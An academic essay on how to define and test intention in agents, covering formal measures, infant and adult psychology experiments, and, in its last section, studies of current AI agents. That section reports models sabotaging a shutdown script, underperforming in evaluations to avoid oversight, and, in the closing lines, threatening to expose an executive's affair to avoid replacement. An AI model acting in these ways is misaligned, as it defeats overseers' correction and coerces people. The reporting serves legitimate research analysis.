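To intend a particular outcome, and not just to affect a variable, the agent must also think its act could lead to that outcome, and the outcome must be the best of those it thinks could result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. She intends the cure and not the death, even if the patient dies.

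Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a surgeon who intends to cure a patient must give the cure a probability above zero, but that probability doesn't have to be below one. They think the definition fits the ordinary use of "intends" best when the act is certain, or nearly certain, to have its effect. If an operation has only a 30 per cent chance of curing the patient, it seems more natural to say that the surgeon hopes to cure her. On this view, a large chance of failure counts against intention more than having no chance of failure does.

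### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) revise this definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their informal version, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

The full version deals with policies and settings. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it observes, and a setting fixes everything that the model leaves to chance. An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if three conditions hold.

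1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes *Y*, and the setting belongs to the settings *W* in which we are going to guarantee that outcome.
2. For some alternative policy π′ in the reference set,

   expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when *Y* turns out in *W* as it would have under π

3. No smaller choice of *Y* or *W* makes this true.

Suppose the parcel robot gains 10 points if the parcel reaches room 12 and loses 1 point for making the trip. It never drops anything, so the trip is worth 9 points, and staying at the desk is worth nothing. If the parcel were going to reach room 12 anyway, staying would be worth 10 points, which is more than the trip, so the robot intends to deliver the parcel. If we guarantee the scuffs on the floor instead, staying is still worth nothing, so the robot doesn't intend the scuffs.

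The definition also covers intermediate goals. The robot intends to get upstairs because, if it were certain to end up there anyway, a plan without the lift would be at least as good as its current one. None of these calculations used the probability that the robot would drop the parcel.

Ward and colleagues prove that, under the definition, an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome in any setting where that outcome is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Their example is a program that recommends videos and scores points while the user watches. It scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make anyone fall asleep, so it doesn't intend the "watching" on those occasions. They point out that the earlier definition implies the opposite, that the program intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, because that definition selects the best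 outcome the program thinks possible.

This requirement may be slightly too strong. The theorem implies that the soldier in the firing squad, whose nine companions won't miss, doesn't intentionally cause the prisoner's death. One could add a variable for whether his own bullet hits, which depends on him, but the prisoner would still die whatever he did.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat a similar case differently. In their version of Frankfurt's example, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. They say that if Jones was certain of this, his degree of blame for the death is zero, although he intends to kill Smith. This is because they measure blame by how much less likely the death would have been if Jones had acted differently. They seem right about his intention, since he contributes to the death just as the soldier does.

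Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version for observers who don't know what the agent wants. The observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy, which would show that it had intended that outcome. When researchers put the coin in front of the original CoinRun agent, it kept running to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places had intended to get the coin, because it stopped heading for the end of the level when a coin was put in front of it. The behavioural version agrees with the original one if the agent always adapts in the best possible way and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

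However, it is hard to distinguish a change of policy from different behaviour under the same policy. A thermostat that leaves the heating off on a sunny day is following the same rule as before. The coin-seeking agent's network also stays the same when the coin moves. If different behaviour is enough for intention, the thermostat seems to intend a warm room, but if the rule has to change, it is unclear whether the coin-seeking agent intends anything.

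### The robot's scope of agency

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) measures evidence of an agent's intention without needing its utilities or beliefs. The paper uses "intention" in a restricted sense, to mean the state of the world that an agent plans towards. It models the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability of each next state after each action.

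Let *P*(π) be the probability that the agent's policy reaches the outcome from its present state. Let *P*max and *P*min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a chosen set would give it. The scope of agency, σ, and the intention-quotient, ρ, are

σ = *P*max − *P*min

ρ = (*P*(π) − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

The scope measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. The quotient measures how close the agent's policy is to the best available one for that outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

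A verdict also requires thresholds. In a case study in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) requires a scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. He then counts a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. He describes these figures as reasonable but arbitrary.

Suppose a passing porter takes the parcel to room 12 one time in ten if the robot stays at the desk. In an ordinary hotel, the robot can deliver the parcel at most nine times in ten. In the third row of the table, the robot has a perfect gripper and nothing in the building goes wrong. In the last row, a conveyor carries the robot and its parcel to room 12 whatever the robot does.

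| Robot | *P*max | *P*min | *P*(π) | Scope | Quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling policy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | None |
| Best policy, sometimes fails | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | Evidence of intention |
| Best policy, cannot fail | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Evidence of intention |
| On the conveyor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0/0 | None |

The second robot fails one time in ten and the third never fails, but both have a quotient of 1. Removing the last chance of failure even increases the scope, because the best policy does better while the worst does as badly as before. So if engineers repair the robot's last fault, they don't remove the evidence that it intends to deliver.

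The robot on the conveyor can't fail either, but the measure is undefined for it because the quotient is zero divided by zero. The scope is also too small for a verdict, and even a defined quotient would mean little with so small a scope. For example, if the conveyor lost one parcel in a hundred unless the robot steered, a robot that steered would have a quotient of 1 but a scope of only 0.01.

This measure requires one available policy to be more likely to fail than another, but the robot need not follow the policy that might fail. The definitions of Ashton and of Ward and colleagues also require alternatives, but the chosen act need not be fallible. Only the agent's alternatives have to include a possibility of failure. Line 1 requires much more than this if "could fail" means that this agent, as it is, really could fail.

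The scope of agency compares the robot's policy with other policies, including ones that nobody has ever installed. A policy here is only a rule that pairs states with actions, and it counts as available if the robot's wheels and gripper could carry it out. A sceptic may object that the worse policies were never available, since the robot has only one program, but the measure doesn't require that this robot could have switched policies at the last moment. It therefore doesn't show, or need to show, that the robot has the power to settle what happens, as Steward requires of an agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, by contrast, set aside the question of determinism and assume that agents always have choices.

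The measure gives the same quotient to a searching program and a lookup table that make the same moves at noughts and crosses, because they have the same policy. A policy can also come close to the best one by chance. Cano Córdoba therefore claims only to find evidence of intention, not intention itself.

### A car at a crossing

A journey passes through many states, and an agent's choices matter more in some than in others. Cano Córdoba and colleagues take a weighted average of the quotients, with the scope of each state as its weight:

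ρ(journey) = Σ σ(*s*)ρ(*s*) / Σ σ(*s*)

Suppose the robot follows the best policy at the desk, where its scope is 0.8, and at the lift, where its scope is 0.6. It then does as badly as it can at the last door, where its scope is 0.1. The quotients are 1, 1 and 0, and their plain average is 0.67. The average weighted by scope is 1.4 divided by 1.5, or about 0.93, because the bad choice came when little depended on it.

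Cano Córdoba tested the method on a simulated car that had hit a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocked the car's view, and a puddle made the road slippery. He had programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The quotient for the recorded journey was 0.73, but the average scope was only 0.18. In those conditions, a car trying to hit the pedestrian and one trying to avoid her would have had fairly similar chances of hitting her, so the journey gave too little evidence for a verdict.

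The method then generates variations on the accident, which can differ in how slippery the road is, where the slippery stretch lies, how cautious the pedestrian is, and whether the truck is there. With 20 variations added to the original journey, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, enough to count as evidence of intention. The evidence came from situations in which the car's choices made more difference.

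Two other cars went through the same test. A cautious one had a quotient of 0.14, which counts as evidence that it did not intend to hit the pedestrian. A reckless one, which ignored the pedestrian completely, still had a middling quotient of 0.53 after 100 journeys, the limit, so the test reached no verdict. This seems right, since a driver who ignores pedestrians isn't trying to hit them. But Cano Córdoba designed the three cars to differ, and he notes that a proper validation would compare the results with people's judgements.

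The thesis also adds a measure of commitment, which Cohen and Levesque had defined in terms of beliefs. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is neither almost hopeless under the best policy nor almost guaranteed under the worst. The robot can therefore stop trying and still count as committed if delivery has become nearly impossible, or if the parcel is almost sure to arrive whatever the robot does. A robot that cannot fail because it always steers well must keep steering well to count as committed, since a worse policy would still lose the parcel.

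### Measuring goals

Other formal work tests whether a system has a goal at all. The comparison between agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues used in their small grid comes from *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the system's behaviour, the probability of each description, agent or device. The comparison doesn't depend on success, because a path that stops short of a goal may still be easier to explain as an attempt to reach it.

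*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If the ramp became faster than the lift, for example, an agent that aimed to deliver quickly would start to take the ramp. The paper's main result is an algorithm that finds the agents in a system, using experiments that change one part and record how the others respond. A system that succeeds every time can pass this test, as long as it would have acted differently if its actions had different effects.

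In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by giving every option the same probability. Their goal-based predictor gives more probability to options that serve the goal better and is otherwise as random as possible, so they call the measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness.

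Suppose the robot chooses between a lift that works and one that doesn't. If it always takes the working lift, a predictor that assumes the goal of delivery can get arbitrarily close to certainty, compared with 50 per cent for the baseline. The gain is one bit, the maximum with two options, so a robot that always makes the right choice gets the highest score. If the robot takes the working lift only 60 per cent of the time, the gain is about 0.03 bits. If both lifts work equally well, knowing the goal doesn't help to predict the choice, and the gain is zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

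### What the tests take for granted

All of these tests require someone to choose a model first. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. An agent can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the person and for the person's death, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If the model has a variable only for the death, and the death stops the trolley, the agent intends the death. They suggest the second model suits someone who can't imagine hitting the person without killing him.

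The set of alternatives matters just as much. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could instead have taken a job that paid the same and pleased his parents, or no job. He assigns a value of 5 to the money, 3 to impressing his girlfriend, 2 to pleasing his parents and −1 to working, so the job he chose has a total value of 7.

If the reference set contains only the option of having no job, fixing the money would make that option worth 5, and fixing his girlfriend's opinion would make it worth 3. Fixing both would make it worth 8, and only then would it be as good as the job he took, so he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the reference set contains only the second job, he would have earned the money anyway. Fixing his girlfriend's opinion raises the value of that job from 6 to 9, so he intends only to impress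 her.

For the car at the crossing, Cano Córdoba excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Comparing ordinary drivers with a car that never moves, and so never hits anyone, could make them look closer to intending a collision than they are.

The sceptic and the defender can also disagree about which policies belong in this set. If it contains only taking the lift and taking the ramp, and the robot always delivers the parcel either way, its scope for delivering the parcel is zero and the measure gives no result, even though the same robot had a scope of 0.9 with a different set. A sceptic might go further and allow only the policy that the robot's program dictates, but a careful pharmacist would also have a scope of zero if we allowed only the policy that her character dictates.

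These tests have the most trouble accounting for an agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car whose camera misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. The car speeds up whenever it enters a slow zone, so by his measure, there is evidence that it intends to speed there, although it is only trying to drive at the limit. He replies that for other road users the car is no different from one that speeds on purpose. This may be enough for deciding who is accountable, but a theory of intention has to distinguish misreading a sign from speeding on purpose.

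An algorithm's beliefs should be easier to examine than a defendant's, because investigators can look inside the algorithm. But as Ashton points out, some learning programs never explicitly predict what their actions will lead to, so there may be no prediction to examine. The behavioural test of Ward and colleagues doesn't require looking inside, but it assumes that the observer's model of the situation matches the agent's. That assumption is a serious difficulty when researchers apply the test to language models.

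Using the agent's model instead of the observer's can reverse the result. The robot whose map leaves out the conveyor has a scope of zero in the actual building. But on its own map, a parcel left at the desk has only one chance in ten of reaching room 12, so the robot's scope is 0.9 and its quotient is 1. If the clerk behind the jammed door intends to stay in her office, then the probabilities in the agent's own model are the ones that matter for intention.

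## When people see intention in a machine's failed attempts

People often judge that something is trying to do something after watching it fail. A woman who sees a man jump three times at a high shelf assumes that he wants something on it, and she may think much the same about a vacuum cleaner that keeps bumping into a chair leg. If failure makes people see intention, a sceptic might conclude that the possibility of failure is part of what they mean by "intention".

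That inference confuses what leads people to attribute an intention with what justifies them. Hospital visitors tend to take anyone in a white coat for a doctor, but a person is a doctor because of her training and licence. The coat is decent evidence only where most people who wear one are doctors. Similarly, an experiment could show that failure prompts people to see intention without showing that failure is good evidence of intention, let alone that intention requires failure.

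### Toddlers and a wooden dumbbell

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-old children an adult who tried to do something with a toy and failed. One toy was a small dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard enough. The adult pulled at the ends, but one of his hands slipped off and the dumbbell stayed whole. Another was a box with a button, which he tried to press with a stick. He missed to the left, then right, then too high. He made three failed attempts with each of five toys, without any words or facial expressions to show that he had failed. After each set of attempts, the child had 20 seconds with the toy.

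Meltzoff tested 40 children in four groups of ten and counted how many of the five "target acts" each child produced, such as pulling the dumbbell apart or pressing the button with the stick.

| What the children saw | Average number of target acts |
|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 4.0 |
| Completed acts | 3.8 |
| The adult handling the toys without trying to do the acts | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 1.2 |

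After seeing the failed attempts, most children went straight to the act that the adult hadn't managed, and eight out of ten did so with the first toy. They could have copied the failures instead, since toddlers do copy pointless movements. Nine of the ten who saw the adult merely handling the toys copied at least one of his movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards.

The children may not have been thinking about the adult's aims, though, because his near misses also brought the right parts of each toy together. When he failed to drop a string of beads into a cylinder, the beads touched its rim, whereas in the handling group he put them down about ten centimetres away. A child might notice that the beads would fit in the cylinder without wondering what anyone wanted. Huang, Heyes and Charman reported in 2002 that infants produced about as many target acts when they had only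 seen the relevant parts placed close together. Meltzoff answers a related worry, that the children hit on the acts by accident, by noting that those whose hands slipped off the dumbbell immediately pulled harder and stopped only when it came apart. This is good evidence of what the children were trying to do, but weaker evidence of what they thought the adult was trying to do.

Even on Meltzoff's interpretation, the experiment doesn't show that failure made the children see an intention. They produced nearly as many target acts after watching the adult succeed, and they may have credited him with the same intentions then. Their behaviour couldn't reveal this, because when the adult succeeds, copying what he did and doing what he intended are the same act. Meltzoff needed the failed attempts to tell whether children were copying the adult's movements or doing what he intended.

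Researchers still use failure in this way. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* tested whether infants assume that a person is unlikely to obstruct her own goals, so the study needed a film in which someone's goal plainly went unmet. Nine-month-olds watched a hand line up three blocks and then reach for a fourth, which a second hand prevented it from getting. For comparison, other infants saw the same film with the fourth block edited out, so that the hands moved identically but the second no longer stopped the first from getting anything.

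Meltzoff's adult was also acting. He wanted to look as if he was trying to pull the dumbbell apart, and he succeeded in that three times. Any child who thought he was trying to pull it apart was mistaken about his intention, though the mistake was reasonable.

### The same slip by a machine

In a second experiment, 60 other children saw only the dumbbell. Half watched a woman's hand slip off the end. The rest watched a pair of mechanical arms with pincers grip the dumbbell, pull outwards and slip off in nearly the same way. Afterwards, 60 per cent of the children who had watched the woman pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who had watched the machine. In the first experiment, two of the ten children who saw no demonstration had pulled it apart, so watching the machine fail doesn't seem to have given children the idea. Both groups watched for more than 98 per cent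 of the time and no child fussed, so the children weren't bored or frightened.

So a failed attempt isn't enough for an 18-month-old to see intention. Meltzoff concludes that children of this age understand people, but not things, in terms of goals and intentions. However, no group saw the machine succeed. If few children had pulled the dumbbell apart even after seeing the machine do it, the result might only show that toddlers prefer to copy people. The machine was also a poor candidate for an agent. Meltzoff says he was not trying to build a robot, and the machine was two arms on a box, moved by a hidden experimenter, with nothing to suggest that it could detect the dumbbell.

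He also cautions that the children may have thought the woman's actions had a goal without thinking that any state of her mind was behind them. Having a goal requires less than having an intention, so even the children's reaction to a person may not amount to the judgement that the sceptic and the defender are arguing about.

Shoji Itakura and colleagues (2008) showed two-year-olds videos of a humanoid robot that tried to handle objects and failed, for example by dropping beads outside a cup. In one video the robot made eye contact with a person, and in another it didn't. The children tended to complete the robot's unfinished actions only if they had seen the eye contact. In *Development of Mentalizing and Communication*, an overview of his research, Itakura (2008) says that children attributed intention to a robot only when they saw it behave like a human and give social signals such as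 eye gaze.

The robot failed in both videos, so its failure doesn't explain the difference. The eye contact wouldn't do much to justify the children's judgement either, because an engineer can add eyes and a turning head to a robot arm without changing how it handles beads. Eye contact is a useful sign of a mind in ordinary life because nearly everything that makes eye contact is an animal or a person, but that won't hold once engineers build robots with eyes.

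### Boxes that always arrive

Babies of five or six months can't show what they think by finishing somebody else's action, so psychologists measure how long they look at an event. Infants tend to look longer at something they didn't expect. Luo and Baillargeon (2005) used this method with five-month-olds in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe the experiment in their review, *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy*.

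The infants first saw a box moving back and forth by itself. Two objects then appeared, and the box went up to one of them and rested against it. In the test, infants looked longer when the box approached the other object, as though they had expected it to keep pursuing the same one. They had no such expectation if only one object had been present earlier, or if a long handle running from the box out through the side of the stage left it unclear whether the box was controlling its own movements.

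The box never missed the object it approached. If these infants credited it with a goal, they did so without seeing it fail, and their judgment depended on whether it could have gone elsewhere. The formal tests of intention also require alternatives, but they don't require past failures.

However, infants don't always need to see a second object. The usual explanation of the one-object result is that the infants couldn't tell which object the box would prefer once it had two. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, tested this explanation with 32 infants and an animated red block. The block always approached a single object along an indirect path. Half the infants saw a wall that made the detour necessary, while the others saw the same path with no wall. Hernik and Southgate then added a second object.

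The infants who had seen the wall looked for 10.8 seconds on average when the block went to the new object, and for 7.4 seconds when it went to the old one. Those who had seen no wall looked for 5.1 and 6.0 seconds, but this difference was not reliable. The first group knew no more than the second about which object the block would prefer, yet they seem to have attributed a goal to it because it took a sensible route round an obstacle. The experiment was small, and Hernik and Southgate excluded 19 further infants, several of whom were fussy or didn't finish. But other experiments also find that infants expect efficient movement. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* reports one in which 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer when a character took a needless detour to its object after a helper had cleared the way. This was a control for an experiment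 that had found no support for a more ambitious hypothesis, that infants understand helping as making another agent better off.

A varied route has a similar effect. Baillargeon and colleagues describe a study by Gergely Csibra in which six-month-olds watched a box go round an obstacle. The infants treated the box as an agent if it sometimes went left and sometimes right, but not if it took the same path every time. This is close to what Braithwaite and Nagel meant by plasticity. Yet 6.5-month-olds in another study treated a humanoid robot as an agent even though its route never varied, so a human shape can apparently substitute for variation.

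Social responses can also be enough for infants to treat an object as an agent. Susan Johnson and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an oval object covered in green fluff that beeped. If an experimenter talked to it and it beeped back, the infants later expected it to keep approaching the same object. If it beeped while she stayed silent, or stayed silent while she talked, they didn't. Beier and Carey (2013) found that beeping in turn isn't always sufficient. Infants of about the same age treated a rounded brown object as an agent if it beeped when an experimenter clapped his hands at it playfully, but not if it beeped when he knocked two sticks together with a blank expression. Beier and Carey think infants have several ways to identify an agent, so either a familiar shape or the right behaviour is enough. Starting to move without a push is less important than psychologists once thought. According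 to *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration*, many studies find that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to attribute a goal.

None of these cues involves failure. A sceptic can fairly reply that, as far as the infants knew, a box that always arrived could still have missed, and that infants might not have attributed a goal to a box they thought was infallible. The experiments can't exclude this, but they do show that infants readily attribute goals to things they have only seen succeed, which would be surprising if failure were the main sign of having a goal.

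### Computers that seem to have a mind of their own

The evidence that failure matters is better for adults. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires of its own. They argue that people attribute minds to things partly because they want to understand and control their surroundings. An unreliable machine is hard to understand or control, and thinking of it as having a mind seems to make sense of what it does.

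In *Chicago Booth's Are you looking at me*, Nicholas Epley, who worked on the same research, gives the example of a car. The driver makes no inferences about it when it starts, but when it doesn't, she attributes a mind to it and gets angry with it. Harris (2020) likewise says that people are more likely to treat things as human when they don't work as intended, and adds that blaming the failure on the thing's mind lets people feel they can predict what it will do next.

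If this explanation is right, though, failure matters only because it is unpredictable. A lift that has been out of order for a year fails every time, but everybody expects it to, so nobody needs to imagine what it is thinking. A lamp that never fails to light the room but occasionally plays a tune may well leave its owner wondering what it is trying to do. In experiments, Waytz and colleagues increased people's tendency to see a mind in a machine by making the machine seem less predictable, and also by giving people a greater incentive to understand it. The second result is hard to explain if people are detecting intention, since an incentive offered to an observer doesn't change the machine she is observing.

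The driver also attributes a different sort of aim than the toddlers did. The toddlers seem to have thought that the adult wanted to pull the dumbbell apart, which he failed to do. Someone who says that her printer hates her is saying that it wants not to print, so by her account it succeeds when it breaks down. Her reaction therefore doesn't support line 1 of the sceptic's argument, which connects an intention with the possibility of falling short of it.

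Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo name three main influences on whether people see nonhuman things as humanlike. The first is how readily the thing reminds people of what they know about humans, which is presumably why eyes and a humanoid shape matter. The second is the wish for company, and the third is the wish to predict and control. A machine's failures can increase the wish to predict it, but so can anything else about it that puzzles observers and matters to them.

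### Cheating and hesitation

Adults distinguish between a robot that makes an error and one that seems to act on purpose. In *No Fair!!* (2010), Elaine Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. With some players, the robot kept to the rules. With others, it sometimes lost a round and announced that it had won. With a third group, it saw that it had lost and changed its gesture to a winning one. People described the robot that cheated in more mental terms than the robot that played fairly. They tended to see the false announcement as a malfunction, but called the change of gesture cheating.

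A programmer had written both departures from the rules into the robot, but the changed gesture looked intentional because it depended on what the other player had done and turned a loss into a win. It also involved an extra movement, which might have made the robot seem livelier. Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 83 players and a robot that always changed its gesture in the same way, whether to win, lose or draw. People noticed the change more often, and protested far more, when it turned a losing hand into a winning one, so the extra movement doesn't explain the reaction. Changing a winning hand into a losing one broke the rules just as much, and also meant failing at the game, but people found it much less provoking.

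Small variations in a robot's timing can also make it seem more human, even though they aren't mistakes. Francesca Ciardo, Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues (2022) had people do a button-pressing task with iCub, a humanoid robot. Sometimes another person controlled the robot, and sometimes a program did. When the program varied the robot's response times as much as a person's vary, people couldn't reliably tell which was in control. They were asked whether a human was controlling the robot, though, not whether the robot intended anything.

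### When a failure is good evidence

People can attribute intention without seeing a failure, but a failure can help justify the attribution. Suppose a man opens a window. The room gets cooler and noisier, and nothing he has done shows which of these he wanted, or whether he wanted either. Suppose instead that the window sticks, and he switches on a fan. It is now much more likely that he wanted to be cooler. The failure is informative because it lets an observer see what he does when the outcome is blocked.

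Meltzoff's adult gave the children this kind of evidence. After a single miss, he could have been aiming at the spot he hit. Three misses on different sides of the button make it more likely that he was aiming at the button, just as the overshooting robot's swings suggest that it is heading for the door between them. The mechanical arms gave almost the same evidence about the dumbbell, since they slipped off one end and then the other. So something other than the slips, such as the woman being a person, must explain why the toddlers reacted differently to her and the machine. They may still have been right to do so.

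A block's detour round a wall is good evidence that it has a goal, and an observer can strengthen that evidence by removing the wall and seeing whether the block goes straight. But an animator can draw a block that does all this and has no goal. A machine's face is even weaker evidence, because it usually has nothing to do with how the machine chooses what to do. Even on Dennett's view, which makes ascribing intentions legitimate if it predicts well, eye contact would count only if machines that make eye contact also behave more like agents in other ways.

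An observer's need to predict is weaker evidence of intention than any of these. Waytz and colleagues found that thinking of a thing as humanlike made it seem more predictable and easier to understand, but this doesn't show that it was more predictable. A driver who thinks her car is sulking could test this by writing down when she expects it to start and comparing her accuracy with that of a mechanic who thinks the battery is flat.

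## Telling mistakes from intended acts in current AI agents

When an AI agent does something its operator didn't want, it matters in practice whether the agent made a mistake. Better skills or clearer instructions may prevent another mistake, but if the agent was aiming at the unwanted result, making it more skilful could make the next case worse.

Suppose the parcel robot leaves a parcel for room 12 in room 14. Perhaps it can't read the worn number plates, or it took "12" to mean the twelfth door along the corridor. The error may also have come from a random choice by its planner. Or its training may have rewarded fast deliveries, and room 14 is nearer the lift. An engineer can test each explanation by changing the suspected cause and watching what the robot does next.

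| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Ask the robot only to read the number plates | It misreads them |
| Misreading the instruction | Tell it that 12 is the number on the door | It goes to room 12 |
| Random variation | Repeat the delivery many times | The parcels end up in different places |
| Unwanted aim | Make room 14 slower to reach than room 12 | It stops leaving parcels in room 14 |

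More than one explanation can be true. A porter may misread a label because he is in a hurry to get home.

### Measuring the component skills

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail because they lack the necessary skills. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but single measurements were unreliable, so it needed several for a good estimate.

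The researchers also gave each model the separate task of estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors. They used these errors to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the larger task and then chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The model's score is

(actual result − random result) / (result its skills allow − random result)

Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, and a model is skilled enough to reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A less skilled model that can reach only 16 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

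Every model took fewer measurements when it needed the block heights for a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower using the ones it had, so it failed to use a skill it possessed. In another task, the models had to plan and build two towers despite random disturbances. None was perfect, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to what their separate skills allowed, so inability explains most of their errors there.

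We can't tell from a low score what else a model might be aiming at. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measuring. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its skills allowed. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

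The method also assumes that models do their best when researchers test their skills separately. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites studies in which models underperformed during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. If a model hides a skill, researchers can mistake an unwanted aim for inability.

### Clarifying the instruction

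In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged the script, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

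Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions didn't make clear to the models which one took priority, since shutting down would stop the models from finishing the maths. They built a similar test with several versions of the instructions and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No warning in advance | 7% |
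| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

A model counted as compliant only if its next action triggered the shutdown, so trying to hand in its answers first was noncompliance. With the clearer instructions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model also complied every time.

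Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explain Gemini's behaviour better than a drive to survive, though they didn't rule out a weak survival drive. Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. Whenever it didn't comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

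Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own. Critics added that a clear instruction can outweigh a motive without removing it. A porter who badly wants to finish his round may still go home at once if his manager tells him going home matters more.

The critics are right that clarifying an instruction can't distinguish an agent that misunderstood from one that understood and then gave way. The last version of the test is more informative. A model that wanted to survive would have had as much reason to resist after the maths as before it, but Gemini never resisted afterwards. This suggests that it had resisted earlier to finish the maths. One of Palisade's researchers later said that he and Nanda agreed that the behaviour came largely from something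 like a drive to complete tasks, not from a general motivation to survive. He still thought that researchers needed to understand much better what motivates models.

The evidence is also uneven across models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of Palisade's results with twelve of the models it tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when their acts would lead to catastrophe.

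### Repeating the run

A single bad result can't show whether an agent would do the same thing again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance measures how widely the results spread around their average. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". If three robots leave parcels at these distances from the right door, their errors divide into bias and variance as follows.

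| Where the robot leaves parcels | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 m to the right | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 m left or 3 m right, equally often | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 m right or 5 m right, equally often | 9 | 4 | 0.31 |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions don't fully explain this, because longer answers to the same question were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

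In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

An agent that behaves inconsistently may still have a consistent aim. For example, an agent might try to avoid shutdown by renaming its shutdown script on one run and changing the script's permissions on another. Its behaviour looks random if researchers record which method it uses, but consistent if they record whether the agent is still running. A consistent error also needn't reveal an unwanted aim, since a robot whose map has two doors swapped will go to the wrong room every time.

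Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They worry that with such a mismatch, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore weak evidence about agents that have learned to cheat because cheating earned rewards.

### Removing what the act would gain

An agent that acts to bring about a result should usually stop when the act no longer helps. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, an AI agent working for a fictional company learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

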